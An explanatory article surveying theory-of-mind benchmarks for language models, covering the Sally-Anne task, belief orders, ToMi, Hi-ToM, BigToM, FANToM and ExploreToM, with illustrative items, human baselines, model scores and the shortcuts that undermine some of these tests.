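# Theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models built from human-authored material

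## What a theory-of-mind test asks, and the parts it is made of

Theory of mind (ToM) is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge to others, and to use them to explain or predict what they do. For example, people use it when they see a colleague patting his pockets at a locked door and conclude that he thinks he has lost his keys. Psychologists have tested this ability in children since the early 1980s. Computer scientists now give similar tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with settled answers that anyone can use to score and compare models.

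Theory-of-mind benchmarks differ in where their text comes from. Some use stories that a program makes by inserting names and places into fixed sentences, or that a language model writes. Others use human-written stories, recorded conversations, novels, films, or people's reports of what they were thinking. The source affects what we can conclude from a score, because a model that does well on a thousand near-identical stories about moved objects may still be unable to follow a phone call between two friends.

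The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff's (1978) study of a chimpanzee. They said that an animal or a person has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because it yields predictions about behaviour. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a man struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. They thought that Sarah had understood what the man wanted, but admitted that this experiment alone could not rule out other explanations, such as that she was completing a familiar sequence of events or picking what she would have done herself.

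Tests for language models have the same weakness, because a right answer is evidence of reasoning about minds only if nothing simpler produces it. A test's construct validity is how far it measures the ability its builders say it measures. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes how researchers still dispute whether models that pass have a theory of mind at all. Researchers also disagree about how people reason about other minds. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, sets out three main accounts: people reason from something like a theory of other minds, simulate the other person using their own mind, or rely on a specialised module in the brain.

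### The Sally-Anne task

Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back. Where will she look for her marble?

Sally will look in the basket because she saw the marble go in and did not see Anne move it, so she believes it is still there. The answer to "Where is the marble really?" is the box. The task needs Sally to have this false belief because if she had stayed and watched, her belief would match reality, and a child who ignored her and just named the marble's location would get full marks.

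Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published this version in 1985, simplifying a task that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner had devised two years earlier. Leslie (2000), in *"Theory of Mind" as a Mechanism of Selective Attention*, reports that 85% of typically developing four-year-olds and 86% of older children with Down syndrome predicted that Sally would look in the basket, compared with 20% of autistic children, whose average age was 12.

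The task is less effective at catching a child or model that always names the marble's first location. The basket is the right answer both when the experimenters ask where Sally will look and when they ask where she put the marble in the beginning, so this strategy passes. It relies on a shortcut, a surface regularity that gives the right answer without any reasoning about minds. Test builders can expose the shortcut by adding a true-belief version, in which Sally watches the move and the right answer is the box.

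Passing the test also takes more than understanding belief. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child has to follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both hiding places. Leslie adds that predicting where Sally will search requires considering her desire as well as her belief, since she would not look anywhere if she did not want the marble.

One comparison separates understanding beliefs from the other abilities the test requires. In a task that Leslie describes, a child photographs a toy cat on a chair, the experimenter lays the picture face down and moves the cat to a bed, and the child says where the cat is in the photograph. The steps match those of the Sally-Anne task, but an out-of-date photograph replaces the out-of-date belief. Most four-year-olds passed both. Autistic children were nearly perfect with photographs but did poorly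 with beliefs, so weak memory or trouble following the events could not easily explain their failure. A language model that fails the Sally-Anne task might have lost track of where the marble was rather than what Sally believed, and a comparison of this kind is needed to tell which.

### Orders of belief

The order of a belief is its depth of nesting. Sally has a first-order belief if she believes that the marble is in the basket. Anne has a second-order belief if she believes that Sally believes it is there. A boy at the window has a third-order belief if he believes that Anne believes that Sally believes it is there.

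*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of benchmarks, gives a version of the classic second-order story about an ice cream van. Mary and John meet an ice cream man in the park, who says he will be there all afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then tells John that he is leaving for the church, and on his way there he runs into Mary and tells her too. The test question is where John thinks Mary will go to buy ice cream. The answer is the park, because John does not know that Mary knows the van is at the church.

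A model can answer correctly at one depth of belief and fail at the next. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on which models must write out what each character believes, illustrates this with a story in which Alice moves a ball from a box to a basket after Bob has left. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box but be wrong about what Bob thinks Alice believes. Because Bob missed the move, he should assume that Alice also believes the ball is in the box. A test with only the question about where Bob will look would not reveal this error.

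Premack and Woodruff put the human limit for nesting mental states at about four steps, after which people become uncomfortable. OmniToM's human annotators found too little reliable evidence in its stories for anything beyond third order. The Hi-ToM benchmark nonetheless reaches fourth order, using stories that a program generates from templates. A program can easily add another layer, whereas people seem rarely to need one in the stories they write.

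### Kinds of mental state

Belief is only one kind of mental state. Benchmarks usually use a list called ATOMS, short for Abilities in Theory of Mind Space. It comes from *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children* (Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues, 2020), which drew on 830 studies and sorted 220 tests into seven categories, with 39 narrower abilities under them, plus a group for tests that span several categories. The table below shows the share of the 830 studies that tested each category and how many of the 13 benchmarks compared in Chen and colleagues' survey cover it.

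| Category | A typical test | Child studies | Benchmarks (of 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Where will Sally look? | 75.5% | 13 |
| Emotions | Is she hiding her disappointment? | 23.9% | 2 |
| Desires | Which snack will he pick, if his taste differs from yours? | 21.4% | 4 |
| Knowledge | Does someone who never looked inside know what is there? | 19.6% | 2 |
| Percepts | What can she see from where she stands? | 11.7% | 3 |
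| Intentions | Did he do it on purpose or by accident? | 4.3% | 5 |
| Non-literal communication | Was that remark sarcastic, or a white lie? | 3.6% | 1 |

Knowledge and belief are easy to confuse. A question about knowledge is about whether a person had access to some information, while a question about belief is about what the person thinks is true, whether or not it is.

The focus on belief began in child psychology and has continued in tests of language models. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 58 papers, found that most work on machine theory of mind had used false-belief tests. A high score on "theory of mind" has therefore often meant a high score in one of the seven categories.

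The counts depend somewhat on how one classifies the tests. Beaudoin and colleagues put each test only under the heading that fits it best. In one test, an elephant is pleased to see a can of her favourite drink, unaware that someone has swapped the contents. They put this test under beliefs, although the child also needs to understand desire and emotion. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) instead gives each task every label that applies, because many experiments address more than one aspect.

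ATOMS is also limited in scope, because its compilers drew it from tests for children under six and deliberately left out moral reasoning and strategic social decisions. A novel or a negotiation will contain plenty that doesn't fit neatly into any of its seven categories.

### The parts of a benchmark item

Consider an invented item:

> Marta tells Owen that the staff meeting starts at three. Owen goes out to lunch and leaves his phone on his desk. The director then moves the meeting to two and messages everyone.
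>
> While he is at lunch, when does Owen think the meeting starts?
>
> (a) At three. (b) At two. (c) He does not know there is a meeting. (d) At half past four.

The three sentences about the office are the source text, which the model has to understand, and the question follows them. The answer key is the set of answers that count as correct, here (a), together with the person or process that decided them. The wrong options are distractors, and they vary in quality. A reader who reports the facts instead of Owen's belief will choose option (b). Almost nobody will choose option (d), because nothing in the story suggests it. With enough distractors like (d), a model could score well by elimination.

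Some items have no distractors, and the model answers them in its own words. *TactfulToM* (2025), a benchmark about white lies, includes such items alongside multiple-choice and two-option questions. Free answers have to be judged against the key, often by another language model.

Each part can have its own origin. A program could have made Owen's whole item from a template, "[A] tells [B] that the [event] starts at [time]", and taken the key from its own record of who received which message. A language model could have written the story at a researcher's request. The source text could also be a real office chat in which Marta, Owen and the director typed their own messages. If a model then wrote the question and the distractors, and three hired readers settled the key, only the chat and the key would be human-authored.

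Such mixtures are common. OmniToM takes its stories from ToMBench, whose builders wrote their material from scratch, and adds 22,343 labelled beliefs produced by a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bawatneh and colleagues chose that model by comparing candidates' output with human annotations of 21 other stories. In *CoMMET*, by contrast, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Pro write new stories patterned on a picture-book test that psychologists had designed for children. Three human experts then reviewed the results, and a later Gemini model graded the answers.

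A score also needs a human baseline for comparison, which is the score of people who answer the same questions under stated conditions. Those conditions can affect the baseline. On the CoMMET stories that a reader can solve from the text alone, people scored 76% without the illustrations and 81% with them. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93% without illustrations. A story counted as correct only if every question about it was answered correctly.

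In the category that combines belief with desire, people scored 25%. In one such CoMMET story, a boy named Leo asks his mother for a toy car, then changes his mind and shouts that he wants a robot. She does not hear him. The cars are sold out, so she buys a robot instead and tells him that the shop had run out of the toy he asked for. To explain Leo's surprise when he opens the bag, the reader must realize that he thought she meant the robot. The low human score on five linked questions like this may reflect real difficulty, lapses of attention or strict marking. A model that scores higher has outperformed those people under that scoring rule, but this does not show that it has better social understanding.

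### Three kinds of human material

Human source text comes in three kinds. People write the first kind for a test, as with the stories in ToMBench. The writer controls which characters see what and can leave out anything that might make the answer doubtful. New items also lower the risk of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test items, their sources or discussions of them. But because the story is written around a question, a reader can often tell which detail matters.

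Other material comes from experiments in which researchers recruit people, give them roles or a task, and record what they say. NegotiationToM uses an existing collection of such dialogues, the two-party negotiations in CaSiNo. The participants choose their own words, and the researchers know much of the situation because they set it up, such as what each side was told to want or could see. But the participants' goals come partly from the researchers, and people in a staged negotiation may not think as they would with their own money at stake. Models may also have already been trained on reused dialogues, a risk that Chen and colleagues raise for NegotiationToM.

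Naturally occurring material is text or speech that people produced for purposes other than a test or experiment, such as novels, films and everyday conversations. It contains the interruptions, shared history and half-finished thoughts that test writers leave out. But the benchmark builder can't control what anyone in it knew, and famous books bring the most obvious form of contamination, because a model may have been trained on the novel and a century of commentary on it. Some cases are borderline, such as a telephone call that two people let a researcher record, which is a real conversation between people who know they are being recorded.

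### What stands in for the truth

Theory-of-mind tests are hard to build because nobody can observe a mental state. Beliefs, as Leslie put it, cannot be "seen, heard, or felt". An arithmetic test doesn't have this problem, because anyone can check the sum.

The difficulty hardly shows in the invented story about Owen, because the writer decides what he heard and what he missed, and there is nothing more to know about him. A novelist can likewise state what a character thinks. If Owen were real and the chat genuine, he might have glimpsed the director's message on a colleague's screen on his way out, or learned long ago that this director always moves meetings forward. There would be a fact about what he believed, but the chat would not contain it, so the answer key would have to rely on some person or other source for a substitute.

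The stand-in is usually a group of annotators who read the material and judge what the speakers thought. Agreement among them shows that readers interpret the text the same way, but they can all be wrong about what Owen thought.

Some researchers use outside evidence. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) uses six recorded dialogues, totaling 1,142 utterances, between a searcher wearing a head camera and a director with a map. Two annotators traced the speakers' mental states from the dialogue, first without video and then with video of the searcher's view and the director's screen. The study treated the traces made with video as the truth and scored both the language models and the annotators' first traces against them. The video shows what was in front of the searcher, but the annotators still had to infer what the searcher noticed and how they interpreted it.

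The remaining possibility is to ask Owen. He has access to his own thoughts, which no annotator has, but he may misremember them by the afternoon or may not want to admit that he saw the message before he went to lunch.

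## ToMi: false-belief stories generated from templates

The quickest way to get thousands of false-belief stories is to generate them from templates. This approach follows bAbi, a set of toy reading tasks from Facebook in which a few short sentences, such as "Mary travelled to the office", are followed by a question about where somebody is. *How Can Memory-Augmented Neural Networks Pass a False-Belief Task?* (Grant, Nematzadeh and Griffiths, 2017) recast the Sally-Anne task in this form. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) then added second-order beliefs and control questions. Other researchers call the result ToM-bAbi.

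ToMi has three types of story. In each, Anne and Sally start in a kitchen with milk in the fridge, and Anne moves the milk to the pantry. In the true-belief story, Sally stays and watches. In the false-belief story, she leaves before the move. In the second-order false-belief story, she leaves before the move, then Anne goes out and Sally comes back. The program treats all containers as transparent, so Sally sees the milk in the pantry, but Anne doesn't know that Sally has seen it.

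| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality: Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First-order: Where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second-order: Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

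The memory and reality questions are controls, which check that a model has followed the events.

Nematzadeh and colleagues used these stories to test four small neural networks trained on 10,000 examples of the same kind. On the easier version of the dataset, with one episode per story, all four scored 100%. But the example stories have four sentences for true belief, five for false belief and seven for second-order belief, so a network could identify the type by counting sentences and produce the right entry from the table without tracking what Sally saw. When Nematzadeh and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences at random, scores fell to between 88% and 96%. They described the dataset as a diagnostic tool and warned that success on such toy tasks is not enough to show reasoning.

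Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, built ToMi to replace it. According to *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours* (Soubki, Murzaku et al., 2024), they considered such formulaic stories a flawed evaluation, especially of models trained on them. ToMi varies the order of events between stories and adds people and remarks irrelevant to the answer.

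### Generating one story

This invented story follows the steps of ToMi's generator. The program picks a kitchen, a second room (a garage), a melon, two containers (a drawer and a bucket) and two characters, Felix and Nora. It randomly assigns Felix to move the melon and Nora to come and go. Every story opens with both characters entering the room and with the object in the first container.

The program then chooses whether Nora changes rooms once or twice. With one change, it shuffles the order of Nora's exit and Felix's move of the melon. Nora has a true belief if the move comes first and a false one if her exit does. Both versions have five sentences, so length no longer indicates the story type. For this story, the program chooses two changes. Nora leaves, Felix moves the melon, and Nora enters the garage, which the program picks at random.

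Finally, the program inserts irrelevant sentences at random points. These can include the comings and goings of a third character and statements that somebody likes or dislikes something. Throughout, it updates a record of who is where and what each character believes:

| Story | In the kitchen | Melon's location | Nora believes | Felix believes | Felix thinks Nora believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
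| 1. Felix entered the kitchen. | Felix | | | | |
| 2. Ivan entered the garage. | Felix | | | | |
| 3. Nora entered the kitchen. | Felix, Nora | | | | |
| 4. The melon is in the drawer. | Felix, Nora | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| 5. Nora exited the kitchen. | Felix | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| 6. Felix dislikes the turnip. | Felix | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| 7. Felix moved the melon to the bucket. | Felix | bucket | drawer | bucket | drawer |
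| 8. Nora entered the garage. | Felix | bucket | drawer | bucket | drawer |

An event changes the beliefs of everyone in the room. Felix's belief about what Nora believes changes only if both of them are there, so the last column still has "drawer" after the move.

Most of the answers are in the last row. The melon is really in the bucket. Nora will look in the drawer and Felix in the bucket, and Felix thinks Nora will look in the drawer. Nora thinks Felix will look in the drawer too, since she doesn't know he moved the melon. The answer to the memory question is also the drawer, and it comes from line 4.

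If Felix had left and Nora had then gone back to the kitchen, this would have been a second-order false-belief story under ToM-bAbi's rule about transparent containers. The generator uses its record to classify each story and discards surplus ones until it has equal numbers of all three types.

### Why researchers generate stories

The rules that produce the story also determine what Nora believes, so nobody has to judge her beliefs as annotators of a real conversation would. The program also lets researchers change one variable at a time. For example, swapping lines 5 and 7 turns the melon story into a true-belief story with the same words, characters and length. Nematzadeh and colleagues also kept the language plain so that errors would reflect a model's reasoning and not its fluency.

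Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, point out that natural stories that make mental states explicit are scarce, and that datasets of human dialogue are small because annotation is expensive. They deliberately chose invented characters, who have no privacy to protect, because a model's mistaken or prying guesses about a real person's mind could harm that person.

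A program can also keep producing stories that no model has seen. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) makes this central to its case for StorySim, a more flexible generator. The researcher writes a storyboard that specifies the characters, a map of the rooms, the number of events and a few events that must happen at set times. StorySim fills in the rest at random without contradicting the storyboard.

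In one set of stories, eight characters move between rooms over 100 events. Bob meets Alice at step 10 and sees her leave for a second room at step 11. Some steps later, while Bob is elsewhere, she moves to a third room and stays there. The question is where Bob thinks Alice is. Getachew and Saparov can lengthen the gap before her unseen move without changing the rest of the design. GPT-4 often failed to follow such specifications when they asked it to write the stories.

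GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 both scored 100% on a five-event story that matched the Sally-Anne task. On random stories of the same length they scored 75% and 87%, which suggests that familiarity helped them with the classic version. Twelve students who answered StorySim questions averaged 96%.

StorySim's main experiment compares two questions with the same answer: where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is, and where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. Every model did far worse on the first, and GPT-5.4, which Getachew and Saparov tested in a 2026 revision, beat the much older GPT-4 by only nine points. The second question specifies which event to look for. To answer the first, a model has to work out that this event determines what Bob thinks, and that extra step is arguably the part that requires theory of mind.

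Some errors on StorySim are not mistakes about beliefs. In a related test, GPT-4 most often failed by replying that it didn't have enough information, and R1 often ran out of space while reconstructing the story. When models did give a wrong answer, it was most often the first room where the two characters had met.

### Shortcuts that remain in ToMi

ToMi's shuffling removes the clue from story length but leaves others. Consider a rule that ignores everyone's movements and looks only at the type of question and the order in which the story mentions the two containers:

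- For memory and second-order questions, name the first container.
- For reality and first-order questions, name the second.

On the melon story, this rule gets five of the six answers right. Its only mistake is answering "the bucket" to the question of where Nora will look. On ToM-bAbi's table it gets 10 of 12 answers right, or 83%, with no mistakes on the second-order false-belief story, which is supposedly the hardest. Having equal numbers of each type does not prevent these high scores. All-or-nothing scoring of each story, as in CoMMET, does help, because the rule then passes one ToM-bAbi story in three and fails the melon story.

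Sclar and colleagues looked for shortcuts by changing the stories. ToMi has only six kinds of sentence, arranged in a limited number of orders. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on 6,000 ToMi examples, which means that they trained an existing model further on this particular task, and it reached 98.5%. They then tested it on three new story structures that used the same kinds of sentence:

| Change to the story | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | GPT-4 with a belief tracker |
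|---|---|---|
| Two false-belief episodes, one after the other | 51% | 100% |
| Three active characters instead of two | 68% | 100% |
| One object moved several times among four containers | 32% | 100% |

The last column gives scores for GPT-4 combined with SymbolicToM, a program by Sclar and colleagues that records which events each character witnessed and passes the model only the relevant sentences. Those scores show that the new stories could be solved by tracking who had seen what. The stories' added complexity is therefore a weak explanation for the decline, and the fine-tuned model had evidently learned something narrower than this kind of tracking.

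The fine-tuned model also did worse when the wording changed. Sclar and colleagues had another GPT-3 model rephrase the templates, so that characters might creep or slither into a room, and removed the bad paraphrases by hand. The fine-tuned model's score fell 40 points on false-belief questions but held steady on the others.

These results concern models that were trained on ToMi. *ToMChallenges* (2023), another set of false-belief stories, argues that irrelevant sentences matter more for such models than for models that have not been trained for the task. A chatbot that has never seen ToMi cannot have learned its patterns. However, Getachew and Saparov think ToMi has very likely leaked into the training data of current models. If it has, the same problem affects those models and is harder to detect.

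### Errors in the answer key

ToMi's answer key follows from rules, but the original release still had some mislabelled second-order questions, which Sclar and colleagues corrected. They also found a less obvious fault: a story can omit which room a container is in. The melon story, for example, leaves out that the drawer is in the kitchen.

In one example, Oliver and Ethan are in a front yard and a hat is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the hat to a box. According to the answer key, Ethan thinks the hat is in the basket. In a study with 20 people, 80% of answers matched the key. When the object was an apple and Oliver moved it to a pantry, only 20% did. People probably assumed that the pantry was in the kitchen, where Ethan would have seen Oliver put the apple there.

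The generator uses boxes and pantries interchangeably, but readers expect a pantry to be in or near a kitchen. Sclar and colleagues resolved the ambiguity about location by adding a sentence that states which room each container is in.

### Hi-ToM: more characters and deeper beliefs

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the ToM-bAbi generator to ask questions up to the fourth order, such as where Ella thinks Jack thinks Noah thinks Emma thinks the pear is. Each story has five characters and averages 26 lines and seven containers, compared with nine lines and two containers in ToMi. The correct answers are spread fairly evenly through the story, so a model gains little by always naming an early or late container. With 15 options per question, random guessing is correct about 6.7% of the time, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes.

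Hi-ToM also lets characters deceive one another. After leaving the room, they may make a false claim to everyone or to one person in private. To keep the answers definite, Hi-ToM adds a rule that a listener believes a speaker who left the room after the listener did, because that speaker may have seen more. In one story, Charlotte leaves while the pear is in a blue suitcase, followed by Aiden and then Isabella. Aiden then announces that the pear is in a blue drawer. Charlotte believes him, but Isabella doesn't because she left after he did.

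Each story comes with a list of these assumptions. A reader who thinks Charlotte should distrust Aiden, perhaps because people in this game keep lying, has to set that view aside. A high score therefore shows that a model can apply the stated rules through several layers, which is a narrower skill than judging whom to believe.

In 2023 GPT-4 scored just under 60%. When He and colleagues counted an answer only if all the lower-order answers for the same story were also right, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the factual question to nearly zero on the fourth-order question. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) includes the benchmark in a comparison of models that reason at length with models that answer directly.

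### How recent models score

The early ToMi scores are out of date. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered all reality and memory questions, 73% of first-order false-belief questions, and 64% of second-order false-belief questions. Its lowest score was 36%, on second-order questions where the belief matched reality.

Scores for 2026 models are scarce. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) describes a plan to run new reasoning models on several benchmarks, including the reworded ToMi. The financial cost and environmental impact proved too high, so the analysis relied on published results for older models.

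*Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on 254 ToMi questions with two options each, so guessing gives 50%. It also includes tests on 154 questions from Hi-ToM.

| Model | ToMi | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023 version) | 72.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, low reasoning effort | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.1% | 41.6% |

A finding that models are no better at Sally-Anne stories after three years of progress would be surprising, and GPT-3.5's scores are a reason to doubt it. GPT-3.5 answered 83.3% of the 96 belief questions correctly. Its total of 72.4% implies that it answered only about 66% of the 158 control questions correctly. A model that does better on beliefs than on plain facts about the story is probably having trouble with the format or the wording. Most of the general-purpose models also had to answer within a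 few words, which left no room to reason.

By contrast, a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that GPT-5 did well on a false-belief task that asked how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 assigned nearly 100% probability to the container that matched the character's belief, at all three levels of reasoning effort. The result can't replace the missing ToMi score because the task was different, but it makes the low figures a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

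### Belief as a record of who was present

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* classifies both ToMi and Hi-ToM as testing only belief, and they cover only a small part of it. In ToMi, as in ToM-bAbi, a character's beliefs depend on which events they witnessed, and being in the room counts as witnessing. SymbolicToM does well on ToMi because answering the questions takes little more than a record of who was present for each event.

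Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails outside small rooms. Anne can be in the USA without seeing everything that happens there. The assumption can also fail in a kitchen if Nora has her back turned.

Better templates can remove a misleading cue or specify where the pantry is. They can also add new sources of belief, as Hi-ToM does with characters' claims and a rule about trust. But Nora might suspect that the melon is in the bucket because Felix always puts fruit there, or because he sounded evasive when she asked about it. The generator would need a rule for each case, and the correct answer would be whatever the person who wrote the rule thought Nora would conclude.

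## BigToM, FANToM and ExploreToM: stories written by language models

ToMi's generator reliably tracks what each character believes, but it can only produce stories about people who enter rooms and move objects. A language model can write about baristas, pearl divers and dog owners, but it often gets the characters' beliefs wrong. In 2023 researchers began to combine the two approaches, using a model to supply the wording and a structure fixed in advance to determine the correct answer.

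### BigToM: filling in a causal template

BigToM's structure is a causal template, a diagram of how one mental state leads to another. What people perceive shapes what they believe, and their beliefs and desires together lead them to act. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), turned the diagram into a list of slots. They showed GPT-4 three examples and had it write one sentence for each slot. One of its stories is about a barista named Noor:

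| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| Desire | Noor wants to make a drink with oat milk. |
| First percept | She fills a pitcher with oat milk. |
| First belief | She thinks the pitcher contains oat milk. |
| Event | A coworker swaps it for almond milk. |
| Percept of the event | Noor sees the swap, or she does not. |
| Action | She goes back to the fridge for oat milk, or she uses what is in the pitcher. |

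A program then chooses which sentences to include. It can ask for three kinds of inference:

- Forward belief: the story states whether Noor saw the swap, and the model infers what she believes.
- Forward action: the story is the same, but the model predicts what she will do, which requires working out her belief first.
- Backward belief: the story leaves out whether she saw the swap and describes what she did next. The model infers her belief from her action.

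Each kind has a true-belief and a false-belief version. The program can include or omit the sentence about Noor's first belief, and it can replace the swap with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play. That makes 24 conditions (3 × 2 × 2 × 2). In a 25th, the question is what Noor believes after filling the pitcher. GPT-4 filled in the template 200 times, which produced 5,000 items.

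These conditions help to locate a failure. A model might answer "oat milk" because it overlooked the swap, so Gandhi and colleagues also counted how often a model got both versions of a story right. GPT-4 had these scores, without any worked example, when the story stated Noor's first belief:

| Inference | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief | 91% | 99% | 90% |
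| Forward action | 98% | 92% | 90% |
| Backward belief | 62% | 77% | 40% |

On backward belief, people scored 82% in the true-belief version and 72% in the false-belief version. Gandhi and colleagues think some uncertainty is unavoidable here, because the reader never learns whether Noor noticed the swap. GPT-4 also tended to choose whatever belief the story stated. When the program left out the sentence stating that belief, GPT-4's true-belief score rose to 86% and its false-belief score fell to 53%.

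The template determines which answer is correct, but GPT-4 wrote the answers, so a muddled sentence can make the answer key wrong. In one item, a teacher named Azola is expecting a package containing a book. The wind blows the package away, and a neighbour leaves a different one, containing a scarf, in its place. Azola then retrieves the original package. The answer marked correct is that she believes the package contains a scarf.

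Gandhi and colleagues estimated that about 3% of BigToM's items had common-sense errors. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) also reported incoherent stories and wrong answers in BigToM. Chung and colleagues later dropped 50 items because their stories lacked the event the answer depended on.

### How people rated the stories

To find out whether GPT-4's items were worse than human ones, Gandhi and colleagues recruited 200 people online to rate 30 items each. Twenty of the 30 came from BigToM, five from SocialIQa, a large benchmark written by crowdworkers, and five from tests written by researchers. Altogether the study covered 200 BigToM items and 50 from each of the other sources, with 20 ratings per item. The raters used a five-point scale to show how far they agreed with three statements about each item. BigToM came first on all three:

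| Statement | Lead over SocialIQa | Lead over expert items |
|---|---|---|
| The story is easy to understand | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The question and answers are clear and relevant | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| The correct answer is unambiguous | 1.54 | 0.33 |
| Average | 1.15 | 0.26 |

The 95% intervals for the averages are 1.07 to 1.24 and 0.18 to 0.35, so neither lead is likely to be due to chance. This is the best evidence that synthetic items are not necessarily worse than human-written ones.

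BigToM's lead over the expert-written stories depends partly on which of those stories it is compared with. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* reports average ratings of 4.42 for Michal Kosinski's conventional false-belief stories, 4.09 for stories from a brain-imaging study, and 3.81 for Tomer Ullman's stories, which deliberately alter the familiar pattern. The expert stories averaged about 4.18 overall, so BigToM's lead puts it at roughly 4.44, about level with the conventional stories, which it most resembles.

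All 200 BigToM items in the study tested forward belief, so the harder backward-belief items, like the one about Azola, were not rated. Two of BigToM's authors rated 2,500 items from all 25 conditions and gave them about 4.3 out of 5 for testing what they were supposed to test, but they were judging their own benchmark. The online raters were asked only about clarity, not whether a real barista would think or behave like Noor.

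### FANToM: leaving and rejoining a conversation

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) moved from stories to conversations in *FANToM*. They argue that narrators tend to reveal characters' mental states, for example by mentioning that Carlos did not see the apple move. People talking to each other rarely give such hints.

InstructGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, wrote 256 conversations in which characters make small talk about topics such as pets. In one of them, Kailey steps away to get a coffee. While she is gone, Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. When Kailey rejoins the conversation, she does not know the dog's breed, although anyone reading the whole transcript does.

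Language models struggled to write good questions about beliefs directly, so Kim and colleagues started from a factual question, "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" They paired it with one answer based on the whole conversation and another based only on what Kailey heard. They then turned this material into six types of question:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think the dog is? (in the model's own words) | She does not know. |
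| The same question, with two options | She does not know. |
| Who can answer the question about the breed? | Linda, David and Sally |
| Can David answer it? (repeated for each character) | Yes |
| The dog is a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David and Sally |
| Does Sally know this? (repeated for each character) | Yes |

All six depend on who was there when Linda mentioned the breed. A model that gets some right and others wrong has what Kim and colleagues call an "illusory" theory of mind. Under their strictest scoring, a model therefore gets credit for a set of questions only if it answers all of them correctly.

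Graduate students in computer science got 87.5% of their 32 sets entirely right. GPT-4 got 26.6% when told to think step by step, although it did far better on individual yes/no questions. A smaller model that Kim and colleagues trained on FANToM roughly matched people on individual question types, but got only 53.7% of complete sets right. The students had a slight advantage because they answered three types of question, while the models' score covers five and excludes free answers, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of 61 points.

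Asking several questions also guards against a shortcut. In the two-option question, the correct answer is always the one based on what the absent character heard, so a model could do well by choosing whichever option contained less information. That would not help it list the people who know the breed.

Crowdworkers checked every conversation, and Kim and colleagues removed the 8.6% of question sets that the workers marked as wrong. *Mind Your Theory* (2024) points out that some questions still imply that a character has a belief when the correct answer is that the character has none. It also notes that nobody in FANToM lies.

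The characters also have no history with each other, which helps keep the answer key correct. If Kailey and Linda were old friends, Kailey might already have met the dog. FANToM's conversations sound more natural than ToMi's stories, but in this respect both benchmarks treat belief as a record of who was present.

### ExploreToM: searching for hard stories

ExploreToM again uses a program that tracks beliefs, but to find stories that a particular model gets wrong. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) first have a language model propose a setting, with names, rooms, objects and topics of conversation that fit together. The program then builds a plot from permitted actions. Characters can enter and leave, move an apple, salt it, or tell someone about it in private or in public.

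The researchers wrote rules for how each action changes everyone's beliefs. A character can also watch in secret, or be in the room but distracted by a phone. This removes ToMi's assumption that anyone in the room sees everything that happens there.

The program extends a plot three actions at a time, generates questions about each version, and puts them to the target model. It uses a standard search algorithm called A*, which gives each partial story *s* a score:

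*f(s) = g(s) + h(s)*

Here *g(s)* is the model's accuracy on questions about the story so far, and *h(s)* is a small penalty that grows as fewer random continuations meet the researcher's requirements, such as having exactly three characters. The program prioritizes stories with low scores, because the model answers many questions about them incorrectly and they can still meet the requirements.

GPT-4o scored 9% on its hardest set, in which characters moved objects between containers and rooms. It did much better on some of the other 17 sets, scoring as high as 77%. It scored 61% on a random sample of 1,000 questions from the stories that the program had built to make it fail. The 9% is therefore a poor estimate of how well GPT-4o handles beliefs in general, because the search was designed to find such weaknesses.

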